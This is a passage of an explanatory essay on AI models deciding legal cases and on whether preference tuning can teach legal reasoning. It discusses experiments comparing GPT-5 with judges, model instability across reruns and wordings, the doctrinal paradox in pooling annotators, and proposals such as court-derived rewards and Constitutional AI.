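Posner and Saran doubt that assumption. South Dakota follows the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which courts consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. According to a comment in the Restatement, a shared home state is "likely" to matter most for damages, so exceptions are possible. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place in Kansas.

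If that ruling was permissible, only the 13 Wyoming judges faced a question with a clear answer, and 10 of them got it right. The comparison would then be 100% for GPT-5 against 77% for the judges, based on a very small sample of judges.

The design also varies the form of the law together with its content, since Wyoming's rule points to the place of the accident and South Dakota's standard favours the parties' home. Judges chose the designated law more often under the rule (77%) than under the standard (46%), though the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the common view that rules constrain judges more, but judges may instead find the place of the accident a more natural basis for the decision. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to add a rule that names the home state and a standard that favours the place of the accident.

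GPT-4.1 scored 50% overall, close to the judges' score, but it chose the designated law every time under the standard and never under the rule. It would have scored 100% on a test with only South Dakota cases. It apparently applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of what the court's own law required.

### A better judge or a worse one?

On the simplest reading, GPT-5 followed the law more faithfully than the judges did. It switched correctly between the two states' tests and ignored the parties' characters, and Posner and Saran found no errors in its written opinions. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both scored 50%.

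The rival reading is that a standard exists to let judges adapt the result to the circumstances, and that GPT-5 misses this. On this view, avoiding an unjust cap is part of a judge's job, and a model that never does so could make the law harsher. The two Wyoming judges who refused to apply the Kansas cap fit this reading well, because both cited a public policy exception, which is a legal argument for departing from the rule.

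The South Dakota judges fit it less well. Of the 26 who departed from the designated law, 14 reasoned that the parties lived in different states, because Rodgers had moved away after the accident. Only their residence at the time of the accident matters, so these judges made a plain mistake. They may also have disliked the cap, but their opinions contain little sign of it. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might have made fewer mistakes in a real case.

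In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like law students, whom few people would want on the bench. This argument is weak because students lack judgement and experience in many ways that the experiment did not test, and it doesn't follow that they are wrong to disregard a defendant's remorse when the question is what the statute requires.

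GPT-5's perfect score under the South Dakota standard is hard to interpret for a different reason. Both of the state's own precedents in the file applied the law of the shared home state. GPT-5 may have weighed the circumstances and found those precedents convincing, or it may treat every standard as a rule. A better test of discretion would supply strong authorities on both sides.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects more broadly to experiments that use models as legal interpreters, arguing that a persuasive, law-like opinion does not prove that any legal reasoning produced it. The car-accident experiment partly answers this objection, because it tests both whether the opinions are convincing and whether the decisions change with the legally relevant facts. But it can't show that GPT-5's stated reasons determined its decisions.

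In one of the published opinions, GPT-5 also wrote that a Hawaii case cited by the defendant was "distinguishable and not controlling" but did not explain what distinguished it, perhaps because the instructions allowed only one short paragraph. The omission still matters because identifying the relevant difference is the central task in the case of the man in the motorised wheelchair, and a correct choice between Kansas and Nebraska does not test whether a model can do it.

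### What the experiments cannot show about tuning

Posner and Saran offer two main explanations for GPT-4o's formalism. The model may have absorbed an "official story", common in textbooks and judicial opinions, in which judges only apply the law. Or its developers may have added guardrails that favour the rule of law. The official story would come mainly from pretraining, and the guardrails from later training, including preference tuning. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because neither experiment tested a version of GPT-4o without preference tuning.

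The discussion in *Judge AI* limits the paper's main conclusion to models without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adds that there is no evidence of how models with such training decide cases. This is confusing, because GPT-4o had such training itself. A proper test of the effect of preference tuning would give the eight accident conditions to one model before and after tuning, with everything else unchanged.

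The closest comparison is *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which tested pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions on 138 short disputes about the meaning of words in insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers damage to car accessories, and the question is whether a GPS unit in the car is an "accessory" in ordinary usage. More than 1,300 Americans had already answered these questions, about 30 for each dispute.

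The team asked each question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the driver was *not* covered. $R^2$ measures how well a model's probabilities predict the share of people who answered "covered". It is 0 if they are no help and 1 if the prediction is perfect. Each cell gives the result before and after tuning:

| Model | $R^2$ with the best wording | "Covered" answers to the basic question | Disputes with the same answer in at least 7 of 9 wordings |
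|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.25 → 0.52 | 28 → 59 | 37 → 80 |
| Llama 8B | 0.04 → 0.20 | 80 → 0 | 46 → 93 |
| Llama 3B | 0.03 → 0.06 | 127 → 53 | 3 → 15 |
| Llama 1B | 0.01 → 0.01 | 138 → 138 | 69 → 0 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 → 0.18 | 70 → 53 | 27 → 30 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.10 → 0.06 | 39 → 131 | 36 → 98 |

A majority of people answered "covered" in 84 of the 138 disputes. Tuning brought the largest Llama model much closer to people's answers, although the tuned version came from a slightly later release than the untuned one. Tuning also made several models more consistent across wordings, but it had unpredictable side effects. The tuned Llama 8B answered "not covered" to the basic question in every dispute, and the tuned Gemma answered "covered" in nearly all of them.

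This is evidence that later training can greatly change a model's legal judgements, in either direction. The comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning, because it covers everything developers did between the two versions. It also measures agreement with ordinary readers rather than the ability to reason from legal authority. A model could perfectly predict what people call an accessory and still fail to identify which precedent binds the court.

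### Asking the same question twice

GPT-5's consistency contrasts with results for earlier models. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split. OpenAI's o1 condensed each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The researchers asked each model 20 times about each case which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to zero.

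They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. They also tested o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 28% of them. The three main models were all unstable on only 24 questions, so the instability was mostly specific to each model.

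A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found none of the analysis unsound. The answers differed because they weighed the arguments differently. In a case about commercial speech, all three models sometimes answered that a restriction went no further than necessary and sometimes that it went too far. Both conclusions may be defensible, but litigants would object if chance decided between them, and Virginia's supreme court removed a judge for settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

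The models also agreed with the actual court only about half the time, from 46% for Gemini to 54% for GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on 70–79% of answers, perhaps because the summaries favoured one side or because the models had similar training. If a developer used a model to label preference pairs on close legal questions, a label could change if the model judged the same pair again, and a second model's agreement would be weak evidence that the label was right.

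GPT-4o's decisions in the war-crimes appeal were also unstable. When Posner and Saran reran it with the same seeds, which are numbers meant to make a model repeat its random choices, 24 of the 100 decisions changed. The overall effects of precedent and sympathy stayed about the same.

Small changes in wording can have larger effects on models' answers. Jonathan Choi, the law professor who compared Thomson's answers with those of ChatGPT and Claude, tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found several models, trained by different methods, to be considerably sensitive to wording. In their own tests, even GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only 5 of the 138 disputes. Some of those wordings contain double negatives that would confuse people too, but answers also sometimes changed with the order of two answer options,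 which should make no difference.

This is a practical problem because judges have begun to ask chatbots what words mean. In 2024 a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked them about "landscaping" in an insurance policy and later about "physically restrained" in the federal sentencing guidelines. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues tested chatbots on two questions of interpretation in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025) and found that very subtle changes to a prompt could reverse the answer. A judge could bias the result unintentionally, and a lawyer could keep rephrasing the question until the chatbot gave the answer they wanted. Waldon and colleagues recommend that judges use chatbots only to look for arguments they may have overlooked.

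Newer models seem more stable, at least on easier questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the designated answer in all 200 runs of the accident case. GPT-5 did so at a temperature of 1, and again after Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions to say it was taking part in an experiment. But the authorities in that case mostly favoured one side, while the 500 appeals had divided experienced judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested no model as recent as GPT-5, so their study doesn't show whether current models still give different answers when asked about the same close case more than once. They have published the questions and their code, and repeating the test on another model would take 10,000 queries.

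## The argument over whether preferences can stand in for legal reasons

The experiments on judging couldn't separate the effect of preference tuning from the rest of a model's training. There is also an argument in principle that preference tuning cannot teach legal reasoning, however well the tuned models score. A sceptic can put it in five premises:

1. Preference tuning fits a model to the choices that raters make.
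2. A legal conclusion is correct because authority and reasons support it, whoever likes it.
3. A choice between two answers does not record the reason for the choice.
4. Experts choose by incompatible standards, so pooling their choices produces a standard that none of them holds.
5. Law changes through official acts, while the preferences a model has learned stay the same.

If all five are true, the model learns what lawyers like, and its answers are legally correct only to the extent that lawyers like correct answers. Parts of this argument are common in research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, object that most current methods train models to follow policies written by companies or to satisfy individual users' preferences. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, objects that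 ordinary human feedback ultimately rests on "unsubstantiated human judgments", but his remedy is more feedback, from lawyers and courts.

### When a lawyer's choice is evidence

The claim that preference tuning fits raters' choices is true by construction, as the DPO loss shows.

The claim about authority is also hard to deny, because legal philosophers who disagree about much else accept it. For Hart, law comes from whoever a society's conventions recognise as its lawmaker. People's attitudes therefore matter to who can make law, since a city council can make by-laws only because officials and citizens treat it as having that power. But once it has that power, a lawyer's opinion of the by-law doesn't affect whether the scooter fine is valid. Caputo cites Hart's comparison of a judge to the scorer in a game, who applies the scoring rule without making it.

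Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, held that moral principles help determine what the law is, and that the community's moral views are one consideration among several. The preferences of a few dozen lawyers labelling answers for a company don't count in the same way, because those lawyers are not the community.

The sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises, because lawyers' choices can be good evidence of which answer is legally better even though they don't make it better. Suppose three lawyers each pick the legally better answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such lawyers, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

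By the same arithmetic, if each lawyer is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time. Lawyers' mistakes are also often correlated, because lawyers read the same textbooks and, as JudgmentBench suggests, tend to prefer longer answers. When the wrong answer is the longer one, adding more lawyers could make the wrong label more likely.

Whether lawyers prefer the answers that legal authority supports is partly an empirical question, and probably depends on the task. An experienced lawyer may notice at once that an answer has missed an issue, but can't tell whether a cited case is still good law without looking it up.

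Some legal questions may have no settled answer, in which case raters' choices can't be evidence of one. Hart thought that at the uncertain edges of a rule, judges have to make "a fresh choice between open alternatives". Paid annotators have no authority to make that choice. A legal system gives it to a particular judge, whose ruling the losing side can usually appeal. Nay similarly argues that surveys, crowdsourced moral labels and developers' own beliefs lack an authoritative way of combining people's views. Legislatures and courts have one, even if political power distorts the result.

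### What a choice leaves out

Hart also gave an example of why a choice without stated reasons teaches so little. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church, to show his son the proper way to behave. The boy can't tell which details to copy. He might think he has to use the same hand, move at the same speed, or put the hat in the same place.

A preference pair is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a lawyer compares two answers to the man in the motorised wheelchair and prefers the one that distinguishes the scooter ruling. That answer is also twice as long as the other and ends with reassuring advice. The label is equally consistent with a preference for attention to precedent, for length or for reassurance. More pairs help only if these features don't always appear together.

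Rubrics address this objection directly because they let the developer reward particular reasons rather than an overall impression. A rubric for the wheelchair question could give one point each for stating the scooter ruling, saying whether it binds the court, and explaining why the rider's inability to walk matters. LexReward's separate score for reasoning is a step in the same direction.

However, a rubric contains only the reasons its author foresaw, so grading with it can undervalue an original argument. Grading against LEXam's reference answers can do the same. A model can also learn to state the listed reasons without relying on them to reach its conclusion.

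Human judges have that second problem too. Dworkin conceded that when principles conflict, a judge's decision may be "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". The judges' explanations in the war-crimes experiment seem to have had the same problem, so it would be unreasonable to require a training method to capture every reason.

Developers can also ask the experts to explain their choices. Caputo describes a University of Washington project that collected questions from an online legal-advice forum, including one about a legal strategy for a mobile game company. The researchers drafted five kinds of response, from a warning that the request broke the rules to a specific answer with facts. Legal experts discussed which response they preferred and what would have changed their minds. It could matter, for example, that many of the game company's users were children.

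The researchers turned these comments into a list of "key dimensions", such as the user's location and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then wrote new versions of each case that varied along a dimension, and members of the public judged an AI's responses to them.

Varying the facts in this way removes much of the ambiguity of a single pair. For the park by-law, a developer could vary whether the machine has a motor, whether the rider can walk and whether the path is busy. If lawyers change their preferred answer only when the rider cannot walk, that fact is evidently what matters to them. But each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, so three facts give 8 cases, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

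Even a complete set of cases would show only which fact mattered, not why. The lawyers may have thought that a disability statute protected the rider, that the scooter ruling had a narrower purpose, or that fining him would be cruel. A court could use only some of these reasons, and they would lead to different results in later cases.

### Feedback from lawyers and from court opinions

Nay proposes that lawyers comment in ordinary language on a model's answers as they work with it, which could teach the model statutory interpretation, argument and reasoning from cases. These comments can include reasons, so they are a much better signal than a choice between answers alone. The United States has more than 1.3 million lawyers, and models could help them evaluate the answers.

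Nay argues that judging a performance is easier than giving one, just as a person who can't do a backflip can still see whether somebody else has done one. The comparison applies less well to law, because checking that the cited cases are real and still good law can take as long as doing the research.

Nay's other proposal is to take the training signal from courts. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), Nay tried this with fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf. Nay thinks this standard could fill the gaps that instructions to an AI system inevitably leave. In an imagined example, a client tells an AI adviser to maximise the chance of having a comfortable sum at retirement. The adviser buys assets that look valuable on paper but the client can't sell without collapsing their price. Telling the adviser to act as the client's fiduciary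 as well is supposed to rule out such results without anyone having to list them all.

Nay began with more than 18,000 US opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. An OpenAI model divided each opinion into steps, and further filtering left just over 500 opinions with a median of seven steps each. A step has three parts:

- **State:** the circumstances, such as an employer offering its staff a retirement plan with 23 to 34 investment options.
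- **Action:** what somebody did, such as M&T Bank adding six expensive, poorly performing funds from a company it had bought.
- **Legal reward:** the court's view of the action, which here was negative.

Nay used the steps only to test models. The best model, from late 2022, predicted the court's view correctly 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer. In reinforcement learning, the court's view would serve as the reward.

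This approach is attractive because the label comes from someone with legal authority, which answers the sceptic's complaint about raters. But the conversion discards much of the law. Nay told the model to leave out material unrelated to the facts, such as discussion of other cases, so the steps omit the precedents that explain the court's view. Thomson Reuters's later preference pairs preserve more of the reasoning because they recorded the rules a court had applied to each issue.

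Another problem with the published M&T Bank example is that three of its six steps begin with what the plaintiffs allege but record it as something the bank did. Early in a US lawsuit, the judge normally assumes the alleged facts are true when deciding whether the claim can go ahead. A "negative" label from such a ruling might mean only that the claim survived, not that the bank broke its duty. The French annotators often disagreed over a similar boundary between a party's claim and the court's own decision. Nay planned to have paralegals check and correct the data.

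### Three judges and one contract

The doctrinal paradox, which arises even when every expert is competent and consistent, supports the sceptic's claim about pooling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the paradox to 1986 work by the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who named it.

In the standard example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay compensation. They all accept the legal doctrine that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

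| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Is the doctrine correct? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the judges accepts each premise of liability, but a majority also rejects liability, just as the annotators did in the earlier example of the scooter fine. The defendant wins if the judges vote on the result, but loses if they vote on each issue and derive the result from those votes. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, notes that both methods have advantages. Voting on the result respects each judge's final view, while voting on the issues gives the court a reason for its decision. Legal scholars have not found a clear solution.

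According to Grossi and Pigozzi's *Judgment Aggregation* (2012), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit added the column for the doctrine. With that column, the table shows a court contradicting itself as well as two voting methods disagreeing.

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can always give a complete and consistent result if it accepts every possible combination of consistent judgements, counts all the judges equally and applies the same test to every proposition.

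The table shows why. Here "liable" means "valid contract and breach". Exactly two judges accept that the contract was valid, exactly two accept that there was a breach, and exactly two accept that the defendant is not liable. A procedure based only on how many judges accept each proposition must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the court holds that there was no valid contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction.

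A court can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. It might vote only on the issues and deduce the result from those votes, or let one judge decide. Developers can do the same with their annotators.

Suppose three lawyers hold these views and label a separate pair of answers on each question. Two prefer "valid contract", two prefer "breach" and two prefer "not liable". Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference rate of two-thirds corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A reward model that fitted these labels would favour each statement by that amount. A language model tuned on its scores could learn to argue that the defendant broke a valid contract and owes nothing, which none of the lawyers believes.

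This example is hypothetical, and real preference pairs usually compare whole answers. Suppose each lawyer ranks the answer that matches their own view first, and the two who reject liability rank the answer that accepts it last. If Lawyer 1's second choice is "valid contract, no breach, not liable", that answer beats each of the other two by two votes to one.

The winning answer is coherent and matches Lawyer 2's view exactly, so the claim that pooling produces a standard nobody holds is too strong. But two of the three lawyers think there was a breach, so the model has learned to give a reason that most of them reject. On the next question it might learn Lawyer 3's view. In the French study, two lawyers disagreed on a third of the passages, which suggests that such splits would be common on hard questions.

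### Written principles and decided cases

Caputo compares two ways of improving on simple human preferences with two theories of how judges decide. Caputo mainly addresses how general models should behave, not models that give legal advice, but the comparison is relevant to both.

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model does the raters' job by comparing pairs of answers using a written list of principles, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic's first list drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. A developer of a legal model could write a principle such as "prefer the answer that relies on the law now in force". Anyone can then read and criticise the standard behind the labels.

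The weakness of relying on principles is that somebody has to interpret them. Anthropic researchers found that a model did surprisingly well with a single instruction, roughly to do what is best for humanity, but they also saw a potentially huge problem in letting the model itself decide what the instruction means. "Prefer the more just answer" would have the same problem.

Caputo compares this method with Dworkin's theory, known as interpretivism. Dworkin imagined an ideal judge called Hercules, who first looks for rules that fit the past decisions and then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin illustrated the process with an English case, *McLoughlin v. O'Brian*. A mother was at home when a road accident injured her husband and children, one of whom died. She heard about it some two hours later, saw her family in hospital and sued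 the careless driver for the shock. English courts had already compensated people who suffered such shock at the scene of an accident or shortly afterwards. Hercules considers six possible rules, which include these three:

- People can recover for emotional injury only if they suffer it at the scene.
- People can recover for any injury, emotional or physical, that the careless person could reasonably have foreseen.
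- The same, except where liability would impose a ruinous burden out of proportion to the person's fault.

The mother loses under the scene-only rule. She wins under the foreseeability rule if her shock was foreseeable, while under the third rule the outcome also depends on the burden that such claims would create. Past awards to people at the scene are compatible with all three rules. Hercules discards the scene-only rule because it draws a line without a principle of justice to explain it. He then has to choose between the other two by deciding which is morally better.

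A reward model has the same problem. If the training pairs all came from accidents with the victim's relatives at the scene, the model could label every pair correctly after learning any of these rules. It would also score 100% on a test set of similar cases, whichever rule it had learned. The rules would lead to different answers only when someone like Mrs McLoughlin asked for advice.

Caputo compares the search for fit by Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, to pretraining, and his moral choice to later tuning. Caputo acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because Hercules already rejects some rules on moral grounds at the first step, whereas pretraining fits patterns in whatever text the developers supply. Caputo also takes a practical suggestion from Dworkin to rank the principles. Dworkin thought that political decisions should generally respect majority opinion, but that this requirement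 weakens or disappears when serious constitutional rights are at stake. A model's constitution could contain similar higher-order principles for settling conflicts.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distrusts general principles of this kind. As a warning, he cites *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by reasoning from the public welfare. Sunstein thinks judges should work by analogy from decided cases and use only the narrow principles they need. People who disagree about morality can often agree at that level. One judge might let the man in the wheelchair into the park because disabled people have a right to equal access, and another because his chair endangers nobody. Sunstein calls such a result an "incompletely theorized agreement".

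Any two cases have infinitely many similarities and differences, so a judge who reasons by analogy needs some view of which similarities count. Sunstein raised this problem himself and later accepted Dworkin's view that principles are needed.

Caputo pairs Sunstein's theory with the University of Washington project, and proposes to combine cases with written principles:

1. People discuss and choose the principles.
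2. A model generates concrete cases that test how each principle applies.
3. People decide the cases and explain their decisions.
4. Decisions that people reach from different principles become fixed points, and the model learns from them together with the principles.

Combining principles with cases deals with the missing reasons better than either method alone, because the principle supplies a reason and the cases show how far it extends. For the McLoughlin problem, a developer could generate cases in which the mother heard the news after ten minutes, two hours or a week, and ask for a decision and a reason for each. The proposal is untested. When Caputo described the Washington project, its researchers had not yet used their cases to train a model. Caputo has since begun working with them.

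A legal model would need a different version of Caputo's proposal. Caputo wants members of the public, not experts, to decide which similarities matter, so that the result represents more points of view. That is reasonable for many questions about how a chatbot should behave, but whether a two-hour delay defeats a mother's claim depends on what the courts have held, not on what the public agrees. For legal questions, statutes and binding decisions would have to be fixed, with raters' judgements used only where those leave a choice.

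### When the law changes, and when lawyers dispute it

Legal fixed points can also move. In 1993 Sunstein gave *Roe v. Wade* as an example of one, and the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. Caputo mentions an older change in free speech law. From 1919, the US government could punish speech that created a "clear and present danger". In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court replaced that test with a narrower one about "imminent lawless action". A preference label based on the old test could have become wrong on the day of the decision, but a reward model trained on it would have kept giving the same scores.

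The usual reply is to use retrieval. Kolt and colleagues, for example, suggest that AI systems consult regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction while in use.

The reply is good but incomplete, because tuning also affects how the model uses the text it retrieves. If raters always preferred answers that followed the scooter ruling, the model may have learned to favour that conclusion and could misread a new by-law that allows scooters. Developers can reduce this risk by varying the law supplied with each question, so that the preferred answer is the one that follows whichever by-law is in force. A preference for applying the current by-law stays correct when the by-law changes. Written principles also help, because developers can revise a principle and have a model relabel the pairs, which is much quicker than retraining human raters and collecting their choices again.

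Retrieval helps less when lawyers have the current text but disagree about what it requires. Kolt and colleagues list the decisions that somebody has to make before an AI system can follow the law. One is jurisdiction, which could depend on where the system operates or where its servers, developer or user are located. Another is the method of interpretation. Textualists, for example, give priority to a law's words, and purposivists to its aims. Kolt and colleagues deliberately avoid choosing between rival theories of law, and present legal compliance as a "lower bound" for AI behaviour that other methods should supplement.

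Fuller's example of a military truck used as a war memorial shows how this affects preference data. A textualist lawyer would probably prefer the answer that the by-law keeps the truck out of the park because it is a vehicle. A purposivist would prefer the answer that lets it in. If a developer recruits both and pools their choices, the label depends on which lawyer annotated the example. Over many statutes, the model could learn to be textualist about parks and purposivist about contracts, with no reason for the difference. It might also end up with a method that nobody chose, which is one possible explanation for GPT-5's formalism in the car-accident case.

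The dispute also complicates the sceptic's position. Even if authority and reasons make a conclusion correct, they do not identify a single correct conclusion when lawyers disagree about how to read the authority. A developer can handle some of these disputes by training the model to report which method the relevant court uses, since that is often on record. Where the court's judges are divided, the model should set out both readings and say that the point is unsettled.

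### Which premises apply beyond pairwise labels

The objection that preference data leave out the reasons for a choice applies only to simple pairwise labels. Rubrics, lawyers' comments and written principles all add reasons to the training signal, although none captures every reason that matters.

What people approve can differ from what is legally correct under every preference method. People decide what a rubric rewards and what a constitution contains, and they can get the law wrong in both. A developer can reduce these errors by tying each rubric item to a checked source, but the item is then correct because of the source, not because an expert approved it.

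Combining several people's judgements is difficult under any method. With rubrics, the disagreement comes earlier, when the writers decide what to include. Anthropic faced this problem when about 1,000 members of the public helped write an alternative constitution for its model. The final 75 principles followed majority opinion and left out those of a dissenting group. Separate labels on connected questions are the most vulnerable to the doctrinal paradox, because nothing forces them to be consistent. A rubric for a whole argument can at least require the conclusion to follow from the premises.

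The objection that the law changes also applies to pretraining data and answer keys, which go out of date just as preferences do. It is a good reason to use retrieval and retrain regularly, but not a reason to choose another form of training over preference tuning.
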